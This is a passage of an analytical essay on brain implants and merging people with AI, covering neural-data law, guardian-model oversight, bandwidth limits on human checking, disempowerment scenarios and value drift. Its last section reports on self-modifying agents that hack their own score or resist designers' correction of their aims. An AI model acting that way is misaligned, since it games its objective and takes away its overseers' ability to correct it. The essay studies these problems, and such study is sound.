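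Competition among suppliers seems to refute Lewis's conclusion about humanity as a whole, provided people really can decline upgrades. It protects individual users less, because each can choose among many suppliers before the operation but depends on one afterward. According to Stealth Optional, Argus II users who wanted another company's implant would have had to pay for the change. Competition would protect users better if rival firms could service each other's implants, and regulators could make this a condition of sale.

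Some buyers may not want protection. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* discusses people who hope to merge with machines and would gladly share all their brain data, and raises the question of whether shops should be free to sell them devices without security controls. The case for letting a buyer choose is strong if only he is at risk, but if he drives a bus, his passengers could also be harmed if a stranger tampers with his implant.

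### Laws that protect the data

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset, made by the American company Emotiv, that recorded his brain's electrical activity. Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

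The wording of Chile's amendment covers more than data. A Chilean whose implant had been secretly altered could argue that the maker had interfered with her brain activity. The court didn't have to consider such a case, because Girardi's device was a headset he could take off.

American state laws are narrower. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California's covers measurements of nerves throughout the body but excludes anything a company infers from other sources, such as typing speed. A Californian whose implant is no longer supported could ask its maker to delete her recordings, but these laws wouldn't require the company to replace the implant's battery.

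### Protecting the device itself

Since 2023, a company that wants to sell a networked medical device in the United States has had to show the FDA how it will find and fix security flaws. This rule helps protect the device's operation from intruders, but it is of little use once the company has closed.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, goes much further, protecting both the data and the device on paper. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions, it calls for common cybersecurity standards and for employers to use neurotechnology only with workers who have opted in and can opt out at any time. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that it covers devices from design to disposal, asks for durable medical products, and tells governments to prohibit pressure on people to enhance themselves. But UN News (2025)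 calls it "non-binding guidance", and a user can't sue under it. The Recommendation also says people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, which helps someone who wants an implant switched off more clearly than someone like Leggett, who wanted hers left on.

#### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI linked to the brain should owe its user the duties of a fiduciary. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to put a client's interests first because the client can't easily check the work. They argue that users of brain implants are in an even weaker position, since the AI may act within milliseconds and on signals the user isn't aware of.

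They list three duties: loyalty, care and confidentiality. To build these into the machine, they would add a separate "guardian model", a program that checks each action the main AI proposes and blocks the disloyal ones. If the implant of the salesman described earlier had started to favour certain products, the guardian should have stopped it. Privacy law might not have covered this, because the maker could influence his choices without sharing his data.

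But anyone who can alter the implant can probably alter the guardian too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that developers may weaken such safeguards under financial pressure, so they also want outside audits, enforceable legal duties and independent trusts to hold the data. A guardian loyal to its user might also overrule her, for example by refusing to share her brain data with a researcher she had chosen to help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would have it warn her, and pause if she seemed confused or under pressure, but then let her decide. A good lawyer does the same, but a program that assesses whether its user is too confused to be obeyed has considerable power over her.

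No legislature appears to have adopted the proposal. Its model law would apply to any business "collecting or processing Neural Data", but it has no provision on keeping an implant running. A firm that shut down its servers and abandoned its users might no longer count as a fiduciary.

NeuroVista had run out of money, so loyalty to Leggett wouldn't have saved her implant. Regulators could instead make companies pay into a maintenance fund before the first operation, and deposit their designs and software with someone who could take over repairs. That would make trials more expensive, and a company as short of investors as NeuroVista might never have started one.

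## Whether a person can direct a machine part abler than the brain

If an implant thinks so much better than its user that she can't tell whether it is doing what she wants, neither a maintenance fund nor an outside audit would help her. People already direct others who know more than they do, as when a client with no legal training tells her lawyer whether to settle. But the client can ask a second lawyer, and both lawyers think at about her speed. Elon Musk believes people could direct something far more capable than a lawyer because, in his view, a smarter part of every human brain already serves a less intelligent part.

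### Musk's argument from the layers of the brain

Musk gave the argument to Urban in 2017 for the Wait But Why essay. He gave it again in August 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. The brain has a limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and lust, and a cortex, which thinks and plans.
2. The cortex is much the abler of the two, yet it mostly works to get the limbic system what it wants.
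3. A digital layer joined to the brain at high bandwidth, meaning that a great deal of information could pass each second, would stand to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
4. So the digital layer would serve its user, although it was far abler than she was.

As his main evidence for the second premise, he told Fridman that people put a huge amount of thought into having sex, mostly without wanting children. He added that phones and laptops already make up a third layer, and that people use this layer to look for sex through dating apps.

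Musk makes the argument tentatively. Brown, in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain*, quotes him in 2019 as saying that "perhaps" a digital layer could coexist peacefully with the limbic system and the cortex. The argument is an analogy, so it depends on what keeps the cortex serving the limbic system and whether the same thing would work on a machine.

The idea that the brain evolved in layers, which Paul MacLean popularised in the 1960s, is poor neuroscience. Urban tells a version in which a reptile's brain acquires a mammal's limbic system and then a thinking cortex on top. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen explain that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, and that the supposedly ancient ones kept changing along with the rest instead of staying fixed while evolution added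 new layers.

Musk could drop the history and still claim that some part of the brain sets aims which an abler part pursues. But the real history weakens his analogy. The brain's parts had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to each other, since animals whose planning worked against their survival left few descendants. The parts also share one body and die with it. A program on a company's servers did not evolve with its user's brain, and it could go on serving other people if the user died.

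The second premise is about half true. People go to the kitchen when they are hungry, but they also diet, go on hunger strike and hold still for injections. When Fridman mentioned the desire for power, Musk said he thought that was limbic too. If every want counts as limbic, the premise can't be false, but it is no longer evidence of how a more capable part treats a less capable one. Musk himself then described a wish to understand the universe, which he called a higher-level goal.

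His own example is also awkward for him, because contraception lets people satisfy a desire while blocking the result that caused the desire to evolve. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and few people want that many. A digital layer might treat its user similarly. If she wanted company because she was lonely, it could remove the loneliness without giving her company.

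Musk told Urban that people who failed to merge with AI might end up like house cats, and that this would be one of the good outcomes. Yet the arrangement he describes inside the brain is somewhat like that between a cat and its owner, who feeds it and opens the door when it asks, but also makes decisions for it, such as when to have it neutered.

Musk expects the digital layer to feel like part of the user, so that when it solved a problem she would say "I got it". Urban found this idea convincing only briefly. Even if Musk is right about the feeling, the experiments with corrected cursors suggest it would be weak evidence of who was in charge.

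### How a small part of the brain could steer a larger one

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has a better account of how a less capable part of the brain might direct a more capable one. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) rejects the layered model and divides the brain by how its parts get their abilities. What he calls the learning subsystem, about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex. It starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The rest, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely fix its circuits in advance.

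The steering part reacts to a few things, such as sweetness, pain and perhaps a friendly face, and sends signals that work as rewards and penalties. The learning part builds a picture of the world and comes to favour plans that lead to reward.

But a brainstem can't understand a plan to take the number 12 bus to a bakery. Byrnes answers that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict reactions that the steering part controls, such as whether the mouth is about to need saliva. When a woman thinks of the bakery, those circuits in effect signal that sugar is likely, and the steering part can use that signal to direct the plan without understanding buses.

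This is the best repair of Musk's argument because it describes how a small, simple system could guide a large, clever one. The steering signals are few and crude, so the argument depends much less on bandwidth than Musk supposes. It depends instead on the abler part having learned what to pursue from those signals, over many years, starting from nearly nothing. Current AI models learn from vast amounts of text and from further training that a company designs, so one wired to a brain would already have formed its habits. To copy the brain's arrangement, engineers would have to train a machine from scratch on one user's rewards, and no one has shown how to do that safely.

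Even the original arrangement fails fairly often. A person who takes cocaine gets the reward without doing anything the reward was for, and an abler learner would presumably find more such shortcuts. Byrnes treats the design of a steering system for a very capable machine as an unsolved problem, and he does not offer the brain as reassurance.

### Ten bits a second

For Musk, speed decides whether people can merge with AI at all. He told Urban that thumbs on a phone are so slow that an AI system would simply "go by itself", and told Fridman that for such a system a conversation with a person would be like talking to a tree. By his reckoning, people communicate less than one bit a second, averaged over a day. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

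He confuses bits with tokens, the fragments of words that AI models process, but his answer is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at roughly 5 bits a word, produces 80,000 bits a day, or about 0.9 bits per second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people convey information in deliberate tasks. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute. English carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At five characters a word, that makes 600 bits a minute, or 10 a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded or memorise packs of cards, although the senses take in something like a billion bits a second. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the figure leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body.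 That seems right, but directing a machine depends mostly on deliberate work.

If 10 bits a second is a limit on thinking, a faster connection to a computer won't raise it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone. Musk told Fridman that implants might reach a million bits a second in about five years. Implants do have some room to improve before they reach the limit, since Casey Harrell's 32 words a minute come to less than 3 bits a second. An implant might also pass on a mental picture that its user would struggle to describe. Beyond those gains, extra capacity would mostly go unused because the person couldn't think fast enough to fill it.

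Sending information from a machine to the brain has a similar problem. The technologist Ramez Naam described to Urban four levels of access to outside knowledge. At the lowest, an answer appears as text in the mind's eye, and at the highest, a person understands *Moby Dick* as if she had read it. Naam thought the highest level might never be possible. The difficulty, according to *SRG 4*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, is that each brain stores concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for delivering them. Bostrom also thought that eyes and ears would be hard to improve on as inputs, and that the brain had other bottlenecks further along.

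#### An hour of reading against an hour of writing

Suppose a woman has one AI agent working for her. It writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second, which is a plausible speed for a current model. She reads 240 words a minute, or 4 a second.

| In one hour | Words | Bits, at 5 a word |
|---|---|---|
| She gives instructions without a pause, at 10 bits a second | 7,200 | 36,000 |
| She reads without a pause | 14,400 | 72,000 |
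| One agent writes | 270,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Ten agents write | 2,700,000 | 13,500,000 |

She would need nearly 19 hours to read what one agent wrote in one hour, and checking it would take longer. This count has her reading at 20 bits a second, so the figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough estimate. Even if she spent the whole hour giving instructions, they could determine less than 3 per cent of the detail in what the agent produced.

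A person can direct a machine part abler than her brain more easily than it might appear. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one thing out of a million, so a few sentences can specify a great deal to a machine that already has a model of which differences matter to her. She gives the aim and the machine fills in the rest, as the agent did with the teapot. This goes wrong when the model is mistaken, because she has left nearly all the details to the machine.

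Shortening the gap between thought and action could make this worse. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 with a headband that turns thoughts into instructions for AI agents. She had just joined Conduit, a company trying to build such a device without surgery. In her story, she is making coffee when she briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate, and an agent starts updating a chart she might like to show the candidate. She presents this as magic, and it would often be useful, but she never asked for the chart. People decide not to act on most of their thoughts, and they would lose the chance to do so if every passing thought could count as an order.

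The woman would lose more of her ability to check the agent than of her ability to command it. She could read a sample, say 28 of the 540 pages it writes in an hour. If one page in ten contained a certain kind of mistake, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If only one of the 540 pages contained something disastrous, her chance of finding it would be about 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn an agent's habits but a poor way to catch a single serious act, which is what someone would worry about most with a very capable machine.

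Some work is much easier to check than to do. A program checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to follow every step to know that it was correct. A user can safely hand a task like that to a machine much abler than she is. Few of the things people want from a personal agent are as easy to check. No program can certify that a letter to an estranged brother struck the right tone. A second AI system could give an opinion, but the user would then have to judge that system too.

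### Teams of people and machines

Musk's plan assumes that a person joined to an AI system would keep contributing something. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider conceded that machines might one day do the thinking alone. He wrote that the partnership between people and computers might last 10 years or 500, but that it should be the most exciting period in the history of thought. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting figures. He wanted computers to take over that part.

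In chess, people could usefully direct programs stronger than themselves for about fifteen years. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in León in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were better than the grandmasters at deciding which program to trust and when. For some years afterwards, people cited this result as a model for work in general. Then the programs improved until a human partner had little to add and could easily make the play worse by overruling them.

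Chess is an easy case for machines, since the rules fix the aim and everything that matters is on the board. In most work, people have to say what they want, and they have information that the machine lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

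Those two examples fit the general pattern. Where people were better than the AI, working together helped, apparently because they could tell when to listen to it. Where the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the AI systems they tested are now outdated. From the pattern, we would still expect the second outcome on more tasks as AI improves.

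Later medical studies mostly fit that expectation. In a study by McDuff and colleagues (2025), doctors listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. An AI model working alone included the right diagnosis 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for doctors who used the model and 34 per cent for doctors with no help. For treatment decisions, Goh and colleagues (2025) found no clear difference between GPT-4 alone and doctors who used it, though both did better than doctors without it.

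In a study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. When AI models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

In this last study, much was lost in communication between people and machine, mainly because people left out symptoms, not knowing which ones mattered, and sometimes failed to pick out the right answer when the model gave it. Typing speed was not the main problem, and the faster link Musk wants would not have helped them know what to mention. An implant that could sense a symptom without waiting for its owner to report it might have helped, but only by bypassing her judgement.

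These studies used models that are now old and tasks with known right answers. The Riemann proof suggests the opposite, because it took months of guidance from an expert. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found it alone, so we can't tell how much the guidance added. People seem likely to stay useful longest in work that includes deciding what needs to be done.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

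If a person adds less and less to the work, she has a reason to hand over more and more of it. Bostrom followed this to its end in 2004, in a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers":

1. Engineers learn to upload minds, which means scanning a brain in thin slices and running a working copy of it on a computer. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic or one for language, and to connect a module from one mind to modules from others.
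3. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standard ones spread.
4. Uploads start to hire modules instead of keeping their own. One rents arithmetic when the accounts are due. Another hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module that examines its goals and makes its decisions for it.
5. A few uploads prefer to do their own thinking, much as some people knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient and over time they lose out.
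6. Eventually no complete minds remain. The economy is richer and cleverer than any before it, and nobody in it is conscious.

Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society. He objects to it because no one would be left to benefit. He doesn't object to machines replacing flesh, since he thinks a conscious mind in silicon would matter as much as any other.

The scenario is unsettling partly because the upload seems to have good control in the early steps. When it hires an executive module, the module serves the upload's goals, perhaps better than the upload could itself, and the upload can cancel the contract. At that stage it might pass all five tests. But the tests assess a user's control, and each step removes a little more of the user.

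Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, which depends on several assumptions. Minds must be divisible into modules that work when strangers combine them. He admits that the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind, if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Similarly, companies keep permanent staff because finding, briefing and checking outside contractors costs money. The outcome also requires that neither the modules nor groups of them are conscious, which nobody knows how to establish.

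Competition also has to be fierce. People today can spend time on inefficient hobbies such as knitting without starving, but Bostrom replies that this depends on slow human reproduction. An upload could copy itself immediately, and the copy would already be an adult. If the number of uploads doubled every week, one would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall until each copy could barely pay for its own computing, and a copy that spent time on a hobby would not survive.

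He argues that if this is the natural course of things, only global coordination could prevent it, by limiting copying or by making human-like minds more profitable. An authority able to enforce this would have much of the power that worried Lewis. A less drastic law that gave every person an income and restricted copying might be enough, though it would have to be in force nearly everywhere.

In a milder version, which needs no uploading, everyone is still conscious and human, but few people decide anything important. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023), an essay on brain interfaces, warns of a gradual separation of humanity from mental work, after which an economy of machines outcompetes people. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that makes much the same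 case as Kaczynski about lost bargaining power and adds that even votes and purchases could lose their influence.

### Merging as a safety strategy

Some people in technology conclude that humans should merge with machines before machines surpass them. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best case, since two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 that brain interfaces could cut the time each exchange between person and machine takes from seconds to milliseconds. According to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023), he thought this would leave people with "meaningful agency" over the world. A person who gives feedback at every step has less reason to let the machine do the planning.

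Buterin has kept to this view. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February 2026 he told the developer of an autonomous AI agent that putting more distance between human feedback and AI was bad for the world.

The newest name for the idea is "coevolution". Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI on 4 December 2026 to work on it, believing that humanity was on course to lose power permanently. *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes McCoy's posts. McCoy worries more about "p(zoo)", the chance that people end up as well-kept animals ruled by kindly machines, than about extinction, which McCoy doesn't think is the most likely outcome. McCoy would slow the development of the most capable models and first use brain technology to make people smarter, so that they could better decide whether to let AI improve itself.

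That order of events is the plan's most attractive part, because smarter people might well make better decisions about AI, but it is also the hardest to achieve. AI is already ahead on many tasks, while no healthy person has an implant that improves thinking. In 2019, Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* quoted Kenneth Shepard, a researcher at Columbia University, on why implants in healthy people were a long shot. Regulators want benefits that far outweigh the risks of surgery. Musk told Fridman that he would consider healthy users once thousands of patients had used the device for years with minimal risk. Neuralink has had just over thirty patients. In 2019 it hoped to reach its first by the end of 2020, but it was about three years late. A pause long enough for coevolution would have to last many years, and governments able to enforce one would already have much of the control that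 merging was supposed to provide.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to the goal of merging as well as the timetable. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather correct the mistake by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask, defer and let people switch them off, though that work is also unfinished. Supporters of merging could fairly reply that the mistake may now be hard to undo, and that people would still have to survive its consequences even if it was avoidable.

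Speed is a harder objection for them to answer. Even with a link that works in milliseconds, people take about a fifth of a second just to react to a light, and much longer to decide whether a plan is wise. If the machine waited for its user at every step, she would slow it down enormously, and a rival who let their machine run without waiting would win the contract or the battle. If it didn't wait, she would be watching it rather than directing it. When Urban raised the difference in speed, Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything but said it was "directionally correct". More bandwidth could be a step in the right direction and still fall far short of giving the user control.

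A slow person can keep control of a fast machine if it must stop for the person's approval at the points that matter. A judge thinks no faster than the lawyers, but nothing happens to the defendant until she rules. Her control comes from the law, which makes everyone wait for her, and doesn't depend on how she delivers her rulings. Musk's hope that billions of people would each hold a small share of the world's AI, so that no one could dominate the rest, doesn't depend on brain implants either. People could hold their shares through agents on their phones, provided a few companies didn't control all the agents.

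Huffman, a software engineer, has sometimes thought a mathematics coprocessor connected to his brain would be handy, but he would refuse an internet connection. That is a sensible distinction. A coprocessor would be far better than he is at arithmetic, but he would choose the sums and could check its answers with a pocket calculator. McCoy's plan, however, seems to require a device that works on the same questions as its user and reaches answers she couldn't have reached. If it advised her to change her mind about something important, she would have to decide whether to believe it, and by then she might be relying partly on the device to make that decision.

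## Upgrades that change what a person wants

An upgrade might change what a person cares about, for instance by making her more ambitious or less upset by other people's troubles. She would then judge that upgrade, and the next one, by values it had helped to form. A device that only advises her to change her mind, by contrast, still leaves the decision to her.

The endorsement test is meant for upgrades that change what a person wants, which a car seldom does. Some patients with brain implants report changes in personality, though the evidence for these is thin. The larger worry is value drift, a gradual change in what a person wants that they would not have approved at the start.

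### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates value drift with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would lower his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

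Suppose that each Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more points of reluctance, but no more.

| Pills taken | Money so far | Reluctance to kill | Lowest level he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100 | 95 |
| 5 | $5 million | 95 | 90 |
| 10 | $10 million | 90 | 85 |
| 50 | $50 million | 50 | 45 |
| 95 | $95 million | 5 | 0 |

After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left. (If each pill removed 1 per cent of what remained, he would lose his reluctance more slowly, but 69 pills would still halve it.) At each pill, the man taking it knew what it did and approved. Gandhi, before any pills, was wrong to plan on stopping at 95 per cent of his reluctance, because the man deciding about the sixth pill would already have been changed by five.

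Gandhi would be safe if he could predict perfectly what his later selves would do. A Gandhi at 5 is willing to go to 0. A Gandhi at 6 refuses the next pill because he knows it would turn him into the Gandhi at 5, who would go on to 0, and a drop of six points is too far for him. By the same reasoning, the Gandhis at 12, 18 and every later multiple of six refuse. The first Gandhi could safely take four pills, because the Gandhi at 96 would stop. But a single mistake about what the last few Gandhis would do moves every stopping point above them, and real people can't predict their own later choices nearly that well.

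Alexander's remedy is to fix a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people come to treat as a dividing line. After five pills, Gandhi would like to move the fence from 95 to 90, so he has to set it in a way he can't change later.

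That is harder than it sounds. The penalty must hurt the man who faces it, and the real Gandhi owned very little. By the sixth pill he also has $5 million and can expect up to $95 million more, so he might let the friend burn his possessions. An oath binds him only as long as he cares about oaths. The friend must not be taking the pills too, and someone must be able to count them. If an implant's software changed every few months and each version made its user slightly less patient, she might never notice which update was equivalent to the sixth pill.

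A limit on how far upgrades can change a person's values also protects any bad values the person starts with. If a violent man took a hundred pills that each made him a little gentler, he might become someone he would once have despised, and his neighbours would welcome the change. Value drift is a loss of control for the person at the start, but the new values may be better or worse than the old ones.

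### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a man who takes more care than Gandhi. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In Parfit's 1984 version, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), the Russian calls the man he may become his "corrupted later self".

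In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise. Parfit compares this with someone who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging, because addiction clouds judgement. But the Russian is of sound mind, and most people think that such a man can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife might still feel bound, since she gave her word to the young man and her husband is only his later self. The arrangement works whether or not he is literally a different person, because the document can't be revoked without her consent.

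The Russian's fence is better than Gandhi's because it settles one decision and leaves his later self free to think what he likes, even to stop being a socialist. A woman about to have an implant could similarly give her sister a two-year veto over any second implant and still be free to change her opinions. The weakness is that the person who holds the veto may change too. The Russian's wife would also live on those estates, and her ideals could fade along with his.

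The older man also has a case, since he may have learned things about land and peasants that the young man didn't know. Families face the same conflict when a relative with dementia wants something different from what she asked for while she was well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes this as a choice between respecting the past self and the current one, and philosophers have not settled it.

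### Choosing without knowing

The Russian could at least look at other landowners and see what he might turn into. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, argues that some choices don't allow even that. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about most. One of her examples is an invitation to become a vampire. Paul (2019) points out that a friend who has already accepted can't explain what it is like. Her argument, put in steps, is this:

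1. To choose rationally, a person weighs how good each outcome would be for her by how likely it is.
2. How good a new kind of experience would be depends largely on what it is like, which she can't know beforehand. In Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, this leaves "a hole" where the value should go.
3. The experience will also change her values, and it isn't clear whether she should judge by the old ones or the new.
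4. So she can't make the choice rationally in the usual way.

Paul advises her to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Curiosity is a real reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it helps little when both options would transform her, so she couldn't rely on it to choose between two implants.

#### Pettigrew's sum

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, thinks that the usual methods of decision theory still work for such choices. A woman deciding whether to become a parent needs to know only how much she is likely to value parenthood, not what it is like. If 70 per cent of people like her value it highly, she can estimate that she has about a 70 per cent chance of doing so too. Paul objects that a choice based on strangers' reports isn't authentically her own. Pettigrew replies that the woman uses the reports to learn about herself,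 and would ignore them if she found out that the strangers differed from her in every other way.

He seems to be right about parenthood. But the first people to try an upgrade will have no such reports, and everyone after them will rely on people the upgrade has already changed.

Pettigrew proposes using a weighted sum to account for the change in values. For example, an implant might make a woman care more about her work and less about her friends. On a scale of 0 to 10, she now rates life with it at 4 and life without it at 6. If she gets the implant, she will come to rate her new life at 9. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. If her present values have a weight of w and her later values a weight of 1 − w, the implant scores 4w + 9(1 − w), and going without it scores 6. With equal weights, the implant scores higher, at 6.5. It scores lower, at 5, if w is 0.8, and the two options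 are equal if w is 0.6.

Her choice therefore depends almost entirely on w, and Pettigrew leaves its value open. If w is close to 1, she will turn down anything that would change her much, perhaps including children. Pettigrew thinks this is a kind of chauvinism about one's current values. For upgrades, a low w seems more dangerous, because an implant that only made her delighted with her life would score 10 by her later values.

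Paul has replied that the sum treats a woman's future self as another person whose wishes she has to accommodate. Pettigrew more or less accepts the comparison. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes such a choice as made on behalf of a group of past, present and future selves, and gives some weight to the past ones too. On that view, the Gandhi at 95 should still give some weight to the wishes of the original Gandhi, who would have been horrified by 90.

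Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a related problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether it leaves people better off by their own judgement. As Pettigrew explains, they worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Upgrades raise the same problem. If 95 per cent of users say they are glad they had an implant, that is good evidence that it made them better off if the implant improves hearing, but poor evidence if it affects what people are glad about.

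#### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard doubts that people usually change their values in one leap. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a slower process that she calls aspiration. For example, someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what is good about it. She has a provisional reason to keep trying, which she will understand fully only if she succeeds. Until then she practices and makes mistakes. Teachers can help, but in Callard's view they usually can't do the learning for her.

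This is a problem for the endorsement test as well as for Paul. Callard argues that people can endorse only what they already value, so endorsement can't be how they come to value something new. A test that counted only a user's old values would rule out good teaching. The test should also count values that a person has worked to acquire, even if the upgrade helped. An implant that made a woman love opera overnight would replace that work. One that let her pick out each voice in a chorus would be more like a teacher, because she would still have to do the listening herself.

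Callard may exaggerate how little the learner starts with. Wolfson complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that the people in Callard's examples have no desire to do what they are learning to do, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who study music already enjoy some of it, and that enjoyment can guide them.

#### School and children

Education and parenthood also change what people want, and hardly anyone says that a mother has lost control of her life to her baby. This is a good objection to treating every change of values as a loss of control. If an upgrade changed its user no more than a degree or a child would, the change alone wouldn't be a reason to refuse it.

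It is harder to say why the ordinary cases are acceptable. They are often gradual. In a review of Callard's *Aspiration*, Thomason points out that people who decide to have children have usually imagined parenthood and spent time with children first, so the change isn't sudden. But being gradual isn't enough to make a change acceptable, because Gandhi's pills were gradual too. Being reversible doesn't explain it either, since parents can't easily go back.

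A more useful difference is who directs the change and how. A teacher gives reasons that a student can argue with, but an implant that adjusted her mood would give her none. No company designs babies or updates them, either, as one could with an implant. Universities, however, may also have an interest in what their students value. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Jennifer Morton's point that students may arrive at elite universities with no wish to protect the elite and leave with an interest in doing so. An implant's maker could have just as strong an interest in its users' values, and a more direct way to change them.

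### Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of Gandhi's problem, in which a program, called an agent, can rewrite itself. The agent chooses actions to score as highly as possible on a measure that represents its aims. Everitt, Filan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The bug lets the agent replace its aim of winning with a rule that gives it the highest possible score whatever happens.

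- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the aims it will have then. It uses the bug, and after that it has no reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present aims but doesn't take into account that rewriting itself will change its later choices. It has no preference either way, so it may ruin itself by accident.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present aims and predicts what its rewritten self would do. It leaves the bug alone, because an agent with full marks for everything would win fewer games.

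Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of a realistic agent serves the original aims as well as the first version would have. The first Gandhi was more like the ignorant agent, because he judged by his present values but assumed that he would keep making the decisions. Setting w to 0 in Pettigrew's sum makes a person judge as the hedonistic agent does, which is another reason to be wary of a low w.

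The realistic agent also has a fault. It protects its original aims, so if its designers gave it the wrong ones, it will resist their attempts to correct them.

The proof assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. Their agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε, and it gives each future step γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is less than 1. They show that by step t its expected loss can reach ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

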